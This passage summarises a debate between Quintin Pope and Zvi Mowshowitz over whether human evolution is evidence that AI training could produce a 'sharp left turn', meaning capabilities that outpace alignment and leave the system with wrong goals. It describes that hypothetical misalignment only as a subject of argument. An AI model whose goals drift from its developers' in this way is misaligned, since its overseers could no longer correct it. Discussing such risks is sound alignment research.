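In a 2022 essay, Pope asks how informative evolution is about AI goals compared with human learning and experiments on trained networks. This is a fair question for anyone who uses evolution as evidence, but it has less force against someone who uses evolution only to notice a possible problem and then examines AI directly.

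Pope's 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attacks the view that training will create something inside a network that improves faster than gradient descent can improve it, much as human abilities have advanced faster than evolution. This is recognisably how Soares uses human history. Soares also argues that good reasoning carries over between fields. That argument needs no evolutionary evidence, so Pope's essay, whose title refers only to evolution, doesn't weaken this part of the case for a sharp left turn.

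### How Pope's critics read him

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote a long response to Pope's 2023 essay, and Pope answered that it greatly misunderstood him. The essay had listed what developers would have to do to produce a sharp left turn for the same reasons that humans went through one. Mowshowitz objected that wrong goals could arise in many more circumstances. Pope replied that his list covered only sharp left turns that happened for those reasons, not other sharp left turns or wrong goals in general.

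Mowshowitz also took Pope's discussion of faster AI research as a general claim that alignment is easy. Pope said he had argued only that this way of speeding up progress would not by itself cause misalignment, and that something else still might. The list's original wording supports Pope's complaint, because it limited the claim to the same causes.

Pope's writing may have contributed to the confusion. He said there was no reason to refer to evolution at all when forecasting the rate of AI development, which sounds broader than the claim he later defended. He also conceded that one of his sentences about systems that learn by themselves could be read in two ways.

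Pope thinks the human jump in abilities is not evidence for a general law that abilities jump whenever one optimising process produces another, because the special conditions of human evolution would have produced the jump anyway. He explained this in terms of probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that such a law exists. If the human jump would have been almost impossible without the law, seeing it should make that person nearly certain of the law. But if the jump would have happened either way, the estimate should stay at 50%.

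One of Mowshowitz's objections addresses this claim directly, so here he and Pope were at least arguing about the same thing. Mowshowitz imagined a world in which civilisation took millions of years to develop at a steady pace and people mostly tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He argued that it would be crazy to have the same expectations about AI in that world as in ours, so what actually happened must be evidence about AI. Pope replied that such a world was close to impossible and would overturn nearly all his models of how optimising processes gain abilities.

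Pope also said that when he explains his objection in person, people very often try to rescue the analogy by changing it, for example by giving evolution's role to the programmers instead of gradient descent. The new version may be better, in which case he should answer it separately. But an objection to the original version is not a straw man just because its defenders have since switched to another. Byrnes's story about Ev also gives evolution's role to the programmers, but he had preferred that mapping since 2021, so he was not changing the analogy to rescue it.
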